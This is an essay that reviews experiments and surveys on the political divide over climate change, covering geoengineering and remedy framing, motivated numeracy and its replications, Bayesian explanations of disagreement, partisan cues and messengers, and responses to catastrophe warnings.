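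An early draft of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that the two groups disagreed less about the research after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. Hierarchical individualists rated the research's validity 0.17 standard deviations higher. Egalitarian communitarians, who were more inclined to believe the warning, rated the research 0.20 standard deviations lower, so about half of the narrowing came from their lower ratings.

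The geoengineering story did not narrow the gap compared with the traffic-light story, and in the American sample the emissions story widened it. The experiment is better evidence that proposing emissions cuts can widen the gap than that proposing geoengineering can narrow it. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, because people hear about climate science while arguing over what to do. That is a fair reason to compare the two remedies with each other, but it does not support the hope that publicity about geoengineering would bring the sides together.

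Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, argues that the experiment did not reduce polarization because its premise was wrong. One weakness is that the paper's abstract calls geoengineering a supplement to cutting emissions, while the scientists in the news story called it a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The stories also differed in their pictures as well as their remedies, so the smokestacks and the banner may have contributed to the effect.

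On average, people who read the emissions story were no more dismissive of the research than people who read about traffic lights. This counts against the view of some psychologists that frightened people protect themselves by denying the danger. People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations, so the results also count against the common worry that the promise of a technical fix will make people complacent.

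Campbell and Kay tested more directly whether disliking the remedy affects how people judge the evidence. Participants read a scientific estimate of future warming and a proposed solution based on either government regulation or the free market. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate when the solution was taxation or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. Democrats showed no such difference, according to Duke University's account.

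If Democrats objected to neither solution, their acceptance of the estimate would probably not change much. To test whether liberals show the same aversion, Campbell and Kay ran a study about crime, since many liberals support gun control and dislike looser gun laws. People with the more liberal view of guns were also more sceptical of a problem when they disliked the proposed solution. This supports the view that solution aversion is a general habit rather than one peculiar to conservatives.

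The 33-point difference among Republicans is very large for an experiment that changed only the proposed remedy. The geoengineering experiment had a much bigger sample and found a far smaller shift among hierarchical individualists. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first concerns a forecast and the second concerns the quality of a study, but the smaller effect is probably the better guide to how much a single news story can shift people's judgments.

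Neither experiment can easily separate dislike of a remedy from identity protection. A carbon tax could cost an individualist money, and it also reminds them which side supports it. To separate the two, researchers would need to test a remedy that sceptics dislike but do not associate with their opponents.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people use their skill with numbers to defend their side. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, they gave 1,111 American adults a numerical problem. In one version, medical researchers had tried a new cream on people with skin rashes, and participants had to say whether those who used it were more likely to get better or worse than those who did not. PolicyLink reproduces the numbers.

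| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which gives the answer. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it (84%), so people did worse with the cream. Two tempting shortcuts make the cream look effective. One is to look only at cream users, of whom 223 got better and 75 got worse. The other is to compare only the number of recoveries, 223 with the cream and 107 without.

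A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In this version, 25% of cream users got better, compared with 16% of the others, so the cream worked, but both shortcuts suggested that it did harm.

For the remaining participants, the rows were relabeled as cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns as falling or rising crime. Again, half saw invented data showing that the ban reduced crime, and half saw invented data showing that it increased crime.

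The problem is hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. In the skin cream versions, political outlook made no meaningful difference, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy chose the right answer. In the gun versions, only 57% of that group did. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and how much better depended on their numerical skill.

| Numeracy score (out of 9) | Advantage when the correct gun answer suited a person's politics | Margin of error |
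|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 points | ±10 |
| 7 | 45 points | ±14 |

Numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. A highly numerate conservative Republican was 21 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points more likely when they showed that it reduced crime. For liberal Democrats, the gap was 32 points when the data showed a reduction in crime and 11 when they showed an increase. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people accept a shortcut when it gives an answer they like, and calculate the rates only when it doesn't.

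The evidence that numerical skill makes partisanship worse is weaker than the evidence that people favour answers that suit their politics. The 20-point difference, between 45 and 25 points, has a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as 4 points. Only about a tenth of the participants scored seven or more, and roughly half of those would have received a gun problem. The estimate for highly numerate people therefore depends on about 55 participants and a statistical model fitted to everyone else.

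Another explanation, which does not involve partisan loyalty, is that people have good reason to check a surprising result. A shopkeeper whose till seems to hold ten times the usual takings will count again, even though he isn't hoping for a smaller sum. Likewise, a Democrat who expects gun bans to work would recheck a table that seemed to show they fail.

One unexpected result fits this explanation. A person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to be ineffective. If so, an expectation not clearly tied to either political side affected accuracy about as much as politics did among the less numerate.

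### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find that skill increases the bias. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with enough people to detect the effect reliably, and chose their analysis before collecting the data, but did not reproduce the finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample, in which people are selected at random from the population instead of volunteering.

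European studies of immigration had similar results. For *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave a similar problem to 746 people in Western Europe. Participants again did better when the answer suited their values, but the highly numerate were no more polarized than the rest. Lind and colleagues (2018) found in *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* that people in Sweden with more numerical ability were less biased.

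An earlier failure to replicate the effect is harder to interpret. Ballarini and Sloman reported it in a study that tested a method for reducing bias. In a post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), the writer asked whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication. That question was reasonable for a single study with another purpose, but it is a much weaker objection to a large study designed as a replication.

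The bias has held up better than the claim about skill, and it does not seem confined to one side. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues quote Guay and Johnston (2022) as finding "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", the idea that conservatives reason this way more than liberals do. When Briggs and colleagues rechecked that work, they first suspected that a difference in numeracy between liberals and conservatives could have distorted the results. Both worldview groups also shifted by similar amounts in the geoengineering experiment.

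These numeracy experiments were all about guns or immigration. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) tested whether thinking harder makes people more partisan about climate. Earlier researchers had compared good reasoners with bad ones, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Bago and colleagues instead varied how much participants could think. Some judged arguments for and against human-caused warming under time pressure while holding something else in memory, and others could take their time.

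Bago and colleagues also measured what participants already believed about climate change, whereas the numeracy experiment did not measure prior beliefs about guns. With more time to think, participants judged the arguments more in line with their earlier beliefs. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, thinking did not increase the influence of party, so Republicans and Democrats who started with the same view of climate change did not disagree more after reasoning about it.

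This is the most relevant experiment on whether reasoning widens the climate divide, and it counts against the strong form of the identity-protection theory. Surveys still find a wider gap among knowledgeable people, but it needs another explanation, such as their closer attention to politics. Kahan could reply that loyalty shaped people's earlier beliefs, so adjusting for those beliefs hides part of loyalty's effect. A single session cannot rule this out because it doesn't show how people came to hold those beliefs.

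### How people can disagree without a motive

Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that most findings offered as evidence of motivated reasoning can be interpreted another way. People who sincerely want the truth may disagree about which sources are credible and so draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Their answers would then look just like those of people defending their side.

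Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how this works. Suppose Anna and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that warming will cause a catastrophic failure of world harvests. Both read a report warning that it will. Anna thinks the report's authors would issue this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Ben agrees with the first figure but puts the second at 80%, because he thinks alarm attracts funding.

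The rule divides the probability of a true warning by the probability of any warning:

chance of catastrophe after the warning = (prior × chance of a warning if real) ÷ [(prior × chance of a warning if real) + ((1 − prior) × chance of a warning if not real)]

For Anna this is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. For Ben it is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The same formula gives what their beliefs would have been if the report had been reassuring.

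| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50% | 50% |
| After a warning | 90% | 53% |
| After a reassuring report | 10% | 33% |

After one report, two people who started with the same estimate differ by 37 points, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If Ben really believes that the authors nearly always raise the alarm, he should learn little from a warning and more from reassurance. He looks biased because a warning raises his estimate by only 3 points while reassurance lowers it by 17, but that belief would justify the difference. He may be badly wrong about the authors, in which case he needs better information about them.

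Distrust of this kind could explain a warning lowering Ben's estimate below 50% only if he thought scientists were more likely to warn of a false danger than a real one. Few people can believe that, so if warnings regularly made sceptics less worried, a motive would become a more plausible explanation.

The same rule can reproduce the pattern in the 2011 study of expertise. For example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is a serious risk might meet a stranger with impressive credentials. The stranger is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If he says the risk is high, the chance that he is a real expert falls from 50% to 26%. If he says it is low, the chance rises to 62%. For someone who starts out 90% sure that the risk is serious, the two figures are reversed.

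Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that when people rate congenial evidence more highly, the cause may be party loyalty or simply the evidence's agreement with what they already thought. Republicans and Democrats differ in their prior beliefs as well as their party, and researchers can randomly assign the evidence a person sees but not the person's party or past.

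This objection applies less to the experiments that vary the remedy. Random assignment gave each group roughly the same mix of earlier beliefs, and whether a government taxes carbon does not affect how strongly the climate responds to it. Trust could still affect the results if readers assume that anyone who mentions a tax is a campaigner. Even so, when Republicans believe a forecast less because of the remedy printed beside it, that is better evidence of a motive than when they doubt an unwelcome expert.

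The Bayesian argument does not rule out identity protection. Ben may distrust climate scientists because his friends do, and because he would lose those friends if he agreed with the scientists. In that case, his desire to keep his friends would have influenced his view of the scientists years before he opened the report.

### Designs that could separate trust from motive

To separate the two accounts, researchers need a message that should not change anyone's trust in its source unless that person wants it to be true. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, constructed such a message. Participants estimated a number on a political subject, choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they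 had to judge which.

A participant who has answered sincerely thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true. Either message is therefore equally likely to come from the honest source or the dishonest one, so the participant can't use it to infer which source sent it. This holds however strong the person's earlier beliefs are and however much they trust the news. Yet Thaler found evidence that participants tended to trust the source more when its message suited their politics, on several subjects including climate change, immigration and gun laws.

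This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a study that compares how Democrats and Republicans react to an ordinary article, but it does not identify the motive. Republicans may prefer a low estimate of climate damage because they want other Republicans to accept them, because they dislike regulation, or because low damage is good news.

An experiment on group standing would have to vary the social risk to participants while keeping the evidence and its source the same. Researchers could, for example, tell a random half of participants that members of their own political group would see their verdict on a climate study, and tell the others that nobody would. They would also need to check participants' beliefs later in private, since people may give insincere verdicts in front of allies.

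Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested a different motive, the wish to excuse one's own selfishness. Their study of 4,000 American adults was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the design before they had any results. This makes it much harder to leave a disappointing finding unpublished.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann tested whether people deny climate change to justify behaving selfishly. Some participants divided $20 between organisations that fight climate change. Others could keep the money, and nearly half of this second group did. If people use denial as an excuse, those who could keep the money should have expressed more doubt about human-caused warming, but the researchers found no sign of this.

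The result weakens the popular idea that people play down climate change to feel better about their cars and flights, although keeping $20 once is a much smaller temptation than a lifetime of driving. It is weak evidence about cultural cognition, because nobody in the experiment risked losing a friend or a place in a group over their answer.

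## Party cues and unexpected messengers

People who distrust climate scientists may have learned that distrust from party leaders. Politicians divided over climate policy before most voters did, but this order does not show that politicians influenced voters. Some researchers have compared what politicians said with how public opinion changed in the following months. Others have attributed the same message or policy to different politicians and checked whether people's answers changed.

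### Congress and public concern, 2002 to 2010

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys of 84,086 people into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. The index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Ohio State University, it stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008.

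The researchers then looked for events that could explain these shifts. Extreme weather and new research in scientific journals had no detectable effect, while major scientific reports and popular science magazines had a small one. News coverage, the recession, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and Al Gore's film had more influence. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) identifies partisan statements as the largest influence. Concern peaked while prominent Republican senators were working with Democrats on climate bills, and it fell as Republicans in Congress began to attack the idea that the threat was serious.

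The paper reports that its analysis explains nearly 80% of the variation in concern, a figure that Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013) quotes along with the list of measures. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had about 18 measures and only 36 quarters of data over the nine years. On average, 18 sets of random numbers would explain about half of the variation across 36 quarters.

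Public concern could also drive elite cues. The researchers measured these cues by counting press statements, votes on climate bills and congressional hearings, and politicians do more of these things when voters care about a subject. Tim Wirth, a former Democratic senator from Colorado, told interviewers that members of Congress vote "based on where their constituents are". The index is also a national average, so it would not have changed if Democrats had grown more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount. The study is therefore evidence about the overall level of concern, not the party gap.

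The recession is the main rival explanation for the fall in concern. According to NCEL, a caucus of environmentally minded state legislators, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found no association between local economic decline and beliefs about climate change in a study of 1,043 people. This makes the recession a less likely cause, though a national financial crisis can frighten people even where it has barely affected the local economy.

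### Climate change compared with evolution

If conservatives doubt climate science because of what politicians say, those who follow the news most closely should doubt it most, but the same pattern should not appear on a subject that politicians seldom argue about. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, used evolution as the comparison because many conservatives also reject the scientific consensus on it. Exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change, but it did not predict their views of evolution.

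Drummond and Fischhoff had found a wider political gap among educated people on both climate and evolution, but exposure to news distinguishes the two subjects. This suggests that conservatives were picking up something about the climate from political debate that they were not picking up about evolution.

Tesler also looked at places and periods with different cues. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. In an international comparison, the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A permanent part of the conservative outlook, such as respect for industry or dislike of regulation, does not easily explain these results, because conservatives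 in the 1990s and abroad presumably shared it.

A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not change views on evolution. This may be partly because people hold their views on evolution more firmly. Many Americans learn them in church as children, and politicians are unlikely to change them. The experiment therefore shows that politicians can still influence climate opinions, but not that they created them.

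### Did Democrats drive Republicans away?

Republican voters could have become sceptical by following their own leaders or by reacting against the other party's. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, Bob Inglis, the congressman who later lost his seat, rejected the issue when he first entered Congress because all he knew about it was that Al Gore wanted action on it.

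Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that many Republican voters reacted in the same way. They used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. They also used a computer program to code news coverage for possible influences on scepticism, including messages from politicians of each party. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism among Republicans and in the country as a whole.

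The standard way to find out which of two series leads the other is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. It starts by predicting scepticism from its own past, then adds the other series to see whether the prediction improves:

scepticism this quarter = a + b × (scepticism last quarter) + c × (Democratic cues last quarter) + error

Suppose that half of Republicans are sceptical and that past trends predict 51% next quarter. If the figure is usually 53% after a quarter with many Democratic statements and 49% after a quarter with few, then c is positive and the statements improve on the prediction from trends alone. The researcher then tests whether scepticism also predicts later Democratic statements. If it does, Democrats may be responding to public doubt as well as causing it.

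A Granger test can show that one thing predicts another even when it doesn't cause it, as Christmas cards predict Christmas. This could have happened with climate opinion in 2009. Democrats issued a burst of statements in the second quarter, when the House was debating the Waxman–Markey bill. According to Brulle and Jenkins, Republicans and conservatives began an all-out push against climate legislation in the second half of the year, and concern then plummeted. The Democratic statements came before the rise in doubt, but so did the Republican attacks that the bill provoked. Researchers can adjust for those attacks only if they measure them well, which would be difficult because many conservatives would have heard them on talk radio or from friends.

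The datasets are also small, with 56 quarters in one series and 29 years in the other. Republican scepticism and Democratic talk about the climate both rose over the period, and any two series that rise together will look related unless the researcher removes the trend.

An experiment avoids these timing problems because random assignment decides who sees which message. Merkley and Stecula ran one on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They conclude from the two studies that reactions against the other party were an important part of the explanation. An experiment can establish that such reactions happen, but not how much of two decades of change they produced. Mechanical Turk users are also more liberal and more interested in politics than most Americans.

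### The same policy from either party

In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy. Some read about a generous policy and others about a strict one, and Cohen varied which party in the House supported it. Liberals favoured the policy if the Democrats backed it and conservatives favoured it if the Republicans did, whether it was generous or strict.

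Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, applied this design to climate policy. In 2014 they described to a national panel of 1,056 people either a cap-and-trade system or a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for cuts in other taxes. They told half the panel that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and told the other half the reverse. People rated their support from −3 to 3.

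| Who proposed the policy | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, with Republicans opposed | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Republicans, with Democrats opposed | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Changing the sponsor removed nearly nine tenths of the gap. The sponsor mattered about as much for the carbon tax, which some conservative economists and politicians favour, as for cap and trade, which people associate with Democrats. It also affected whether people agreed to email their representative in support of a proposal. Among Republicans, 30% agreed when the proposal was Republican and 22% when it was Democratic. Among Democrats, 30% agreed when it was Republican and 43% when it was Democratic. Yet 86% of participants said that a good citizen should give more weight to a policy's content than to the parties' positions.

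The experiment can't separate the effects of the two parties' cues, because every participant read about both. A Republican who preferred the Republican version may have been following Republicans, avoiding Democrats or doing both. To tell these apart, some participants would have to read the policy with no sponsor. The experiment also measured support for a policy, which depends on trust in whoever will carry it out. A Republican might reasonably suspect that Democrats would later stop returning the money from a carbon tax.

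Van Boven and colleagues argue that disbelief in climate change cannot be the main obstacle to climate policy, since most Republicans believe in it. In their surveys, 70% of Republicans counted as believers in 2014 and 63% in 2016, far above the 20% who told Pew in 2016 that warming was mostly due to human activity. The researchers first showed people a definition based on statements from the Environmental Protection Agency, then counted as a believer anyone whose average agreement with four statements was above the midpoint. Someone who strongly agreed that the climate was changing but mildly disagreed that humans were responsible could qualify. The surveys are better evidence that few Republicans reject climate change entirely than that most accept that humans are causing it.

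### Republicans and Democrats under Trump

*Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) uses Donald Trump to test whether citizens follow leaders on their own side. Trump questions global warming and opposes efforts to limit it, so if Republicans follow him, their scepticism should have grown during his presidency.

Polls only partly support that prediction. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 40% in March 2017 to 35% a year later, and the share who thought most scientists agreed that warming was happening fell from 53% to 42%. A Gallup poll of 1,000 adults includes only about 300 Republicans, so the 5-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point drop probably isn't. The share who blamed human activity has since fallen further in Gallup's polls, but Pew's figures for Republicans have hardly changed.

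*Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* followed people through the 2016 election and found that belief in climate change fell overall immediately afterwards, while feelings toward the Republican Party grew warmer. The study had no comparison group that missed the election, so it is hard to say what caused the fall. The fall did not last among Democrats, whose worry about global warming has averaged 20 points higher since 2017 than in the eight years before.

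The out-group explanation would predict that rise if it applied to Democrats too. Grist describes how a Trump tweet mocking global warming during a cold snap gives his critics a view to reject. But Democrats were also hearing their own leaders condemn his climate policies, so they could equally have been following those leaders. Either way, the change since 2017 has been larger among Trump's opponents than among his supporters.

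A single statement from a leader may not move many people, though small effects could add up over twenty years. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that the party cues in real news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* cites earlier research that found presidents had much less power over public attitudes than people tend to imagine. Survey experiments usually state the parties' positions in a sentence or two that participants can hardly miss, but newspaper readers may skip those positions or already know them.

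Following has better experimental support than recoil, because Tesler's experiment and the tests of Republican messengers below both suggest that Republicans respond to other Republicans. Recoil fits better with the sharp fall in Republican belief that began under a nominee who favoured cap and trade. Both could be true of different people. Republican politicians who knew little about climate change may have rejected it because of Gore, as Inglis did, and their voters may then have followed them.

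If Republicans mainly follow their own leaders, a change among those leaders would help narrow the partisan gap whatever Democrats did. If they mainly react against Democratic leaders, prominent Democrats might do more to narrow it by talking about the climate less, though that would leave the subject to the people who say the least about it.

### Why an unexpected statement is persuasive

Listeners learn little from a statement that the speaker would have made whether or not it was true. Suppose a Republican voter thinks there is a 40% chance that climate change is a serious threat, and expects nearly every Democratic politician to call it serious regardless. The voter expects few Republican politicians to say so even if it is true, because they could lose their seats, and almost none to say so if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the voter should then raise the 40% estimate much more after hearing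 a Republican politician call climate change serious than after hearing a Democratic politician say the same thing.

| Speaker who calls the threat serious | Chance of saying so if it is | Chance of saying so if it isn't | Voter's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic politician | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Republican politician | 30% | 3% | 87% |

The strength of each statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the politician is to make it if the threat is real than if it is not. The Democrat's statement is about equally likely in both cases, while the Republican's is ten times as likely if the threat is real. The invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, but the reasoning works even if the voter feels no loyalty to Republicans.

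Voters can also change their minds about the speaker. Most hierarchical individualists refused to accept an alarmed scientist as an expert. Republicans may similarly decide that a politician who worries about the climate is not really a Republican, in which case the statement is no longer surprising.

### Republicans who contradict other Republicans

Political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested how much the messenger matters and described the results in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). All 1,338 participants read an article in which Republican senator Jim Inhofe called climate regulation "alarmist" and said nobody had proved that rising temperatures would lead to the predicted catastrophes. One group read only this, while the others also read a rebuttal by scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican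 politicians. The rebuttals were nearly identical and mentioned possible warming of 4.8°C by 2100.

Scientists moderately increased belief in the scientific consensus among participants overall. But a Republican politician was most likely to persuade Republicans and independents. The difference was largest on whether climate change is serious, where the Republican had up to 15% more effect than the scientists. The Democratic politicians had the least influence in almost every case.

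An earlier pilot study of 970 people shows the size of these effects more clearly. It used real quotations, so the wording varied as well as the speaker. The table shows Republicans' average agreement on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Who rebutted the sceptical senator | Climate change exists | Human activity affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Scientists | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Democrats | 6.5 | 5.5 |
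| Republicans | 7.6 | 6.2 |

Each group had only 46 to 64 Republicans. The Republican rebuttal raised belief that climate change exists by 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.8. The 0.8-point rise on the question about human activity had a margin of error of about 0.9, so it could be due to chance. The Republican politicians' advantage over the scientists could also be due to chance on both questions. The main study had only about 67 Republicans in each group. The only scientist it named was James Hansen, whom conservatives had been criticising for a quarter of a century, so another scientist might have been more persuasive.

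Neither study found that Democratic politicians made Republicans more sceptical. This is evidence against the idea that every Democratic message drives Republicans away, but it is weak evidence about how the divide began. By 2015 Republicans already knew where Democrats stood, so they would have learned nothing new from another reminder. In the early 1990s, many of them would have been learning the Democratic position for the first time.

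For Republican listeners, a Republican who speaks up for climate science is both a surprising source and a member of their own party, so their response could be due to either. Democrats' responses help separate the two, because such a speaker is surprising to them but does not belong to their party. In the main study, Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a Republican rebuttal than after a Democratic one, which suggests that surprise matters on its own. In the pilot, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured everyone's opinions immediately after the article, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts.

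### Military and religious messengers

Concern about the climate might also surprise conservatives when it comes from retired military officers or evangelical Christians, who, unlike Republican politicians, do not have to run in a Republican primary. Retired officers have spent their careers assessing threats, and few people think of them as environmental activists. Evangelical Christians share a faith with much of the Republican Party.

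Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested such messengers outside the laboratory. For one month, they showed online videos about climate change to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included an evangelical Christian and a retired military officer. Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* identifies the districts as Missouri's 2nd and Georgia's 7th.

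The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. According to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and more of them accepted that humans were causing it. Some Democrats were persuaded too, so there was no sign that messages designed for one party alienated the other.

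A gain of a few points in a month is a good result for an advertising campaign, because viewers could ignore the videos and were seeing plenty of other political material. But it is small compared with the party gap. In Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were 54 points more likely than Republicans to say that humans are the main cause of warming. A lasting 5-point rise among Republicans would close less than a tenth of that gap, and surveys taken at the end of a one-month campaign cannot show whether the rise lasted.

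The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from the speakers, because the videos differed from ordinary climate messages in content as well as speaker, and nobody saw the same script read by an environmental campaigner. The Journalist's Resource quotes the researchers' caution that changes in basic beliefs do not always lead to changes in behaviour or support for policy. The districts were politically mixed, so Republicans there may have been easier to persuade than Republicans in places where nearly everyone they know is sceptical.

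### Why few Republican politicians speak up

Republican politicians may be persuasive on this subject, but few of them try, perhaps because many agree with the sceptics. Guber cites a count by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, of 182 members of the 2015–16 Congress, all Republicans, who denied global warming or questioned its human cause. More than 100 other Republicans in Congress had not done so, but those who stay silent give voters no cue to follow.

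Primaries give these members a reason to keep quiet. If a district has 100 voters, 45 of them Republicans, and 50 of the other voters and 10 of the Republicans worry about global warming, then 60% of the district is worried. But 35 of the 45 people who can vote in the Republican primary are not worried, and a Republican has to win that primary to reach the general election.

Real districts can look much like this. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* reports that 68% of voters in Tom Kean Jr.'s New Jersey district worry about global warming, as do 60% in Jen Kiggans's Virginia district and 58% in Mariannette Miller-Meeks's in Iowa. The liberal magazine presents going against these voters as cowardice, but its figures cover all voters, and the members had to think about primary voters.

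David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, told Van Boven and colleagues that the problem extends beyond any one election. Very conservative districts elect very conservative members, who then choose the party's leaders in Congress, who in turn decide committee assignments and which bills go forward. Skaggs said the same happens among Democrats. A member who breaks ranks may lose influence in Congress even after winning a primary.

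Fear of other Republicans can silence even those who don't face a primary election. Inglis described speaking about the climate at a Republican conference in Utah, where nobody asked a question. He believed they were afraid that one loud sceptic would attack anyone who did. Some of the audience agreed with him in private. If many people stay quiet for this reason, they may all overestimate how sceptical their party is.

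Few Republican leaders now give the opposite cue. The Center for American Progress' *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration* calculates that climate deniers hold 69% of federal leadership positions, compared with 50% in 2019–20. This figure is the average of the percentages for four small groups, one of which includes the president and vice president, so replacing one person can change it by as much as 12 points. Still, Republican voters who look to the party's national leaders will mostly hear doubt about climate change.

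This leaves retired politicians and officers as the easiest messengers to recruit, since voters can no longer punish them. For the same reason, they are less convincing than serving politicians would be. Voters have good reason to think a senator who risks a seat by warning about the climate is sincere, but they expect such warnings from a former congressman who now campaigns on the subject for a living.

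## Experiments with messages about catastrophe

Most experiments on the climate divide vary who delivers a message or which remedy comes with it, but few vary how severe an outcome the message describes. In the geoengineering experiment, for example, everyone read the same dire article, so the results cannot show the effect of the warning itself. Researchers also usually measure belief in human-caused warming or general concern rather than responses to a worst-case argument.

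A smaller body of evidence concerns catastrophe warnings. A warning widens the gap between liberals and conservatives if conservatives react against it or if it persuades them less than it persuades liberals. Suppose that 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support limits on emissions. If a warning raises support to 85% and 41%, the gap grows from 40 points to 44, even though support rose in both groups.

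### Whether the news exaggerates

Since 1997 Gallup has asked Americans whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, underestimates it or gets it right. Of the questions in long-running polls, this one comes closest to measuring how people receive warnings. Gallup also asks whether global warming will threaten people's way of life during their lifetime. In March 2026 the parties' answers differed widely on both questions.

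| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| News exaggerates | 3% | 30% | 71% |
| News is correct | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| News underestimates | 65% | 46% | 14% |
| Expect a threat to their way of life | 68% | 47% | 12% |

Disbelief in warming does not account for all of the Republican answers. Only 36% of Republicans say the effects will never happen, so at least 35% of Republicans think the news exaggerates but do not rule out warming altogether. And while 28% say the effects have already begun, only 12% expect a threat to their own way of life. So more than half of the Republicans who think warming is already having effects do not expect it to threaten them, compared with at least about one in six of the Democrats who think so. The question about a threat covers only a person's own lifetime, however, so an older person could fear a catastrophe in 2100 and still answer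 no.

Nationally, the share of people who say the news exaggerates climate change rose from 31% in 1997 to 48% in 2010 (Medical Xpress, 2010) and is now 32%. Since 1997, the share who think the news is correct has fallen from 34% to 21%, mostly because more people now say it underestimates the problem. The share who expect climate change to threaten their way of life rose from 25% to 45% over the same period.

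Only experiments can show how a warning affects the people who read it, because poll answers also change for other reasons. The share of Americans who said the news exaggerates global warming rose from 30% in 2006, the year of Al Gore's film, to a peak in 2010. This isn't clear evidence of a backlash against warnings, because belief in warming itself fell after 2008, which would make more people call the news exaggerated whatever its tone. Answers can also change quickly for political reasons. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who say "exaggerates" fell by nine points, and the share of Republicans who say "underestimates" rose from 6% to 14%. Gallup suggests that Donald Trump's reversal of climate policy may explain why more Americans now think the news plays the problem down.

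### Dire messages and belief in a just world

The best-known experiments on the subject are also among the smallest. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. They argued that a forecast of disaster for innocent people threatens this belief, and that denying the forecast removes the threat.

In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a dire message that presented the problem as either solvable or unsolvable. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, scepticism fell after the solvable version and rose after the unsolvable one. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

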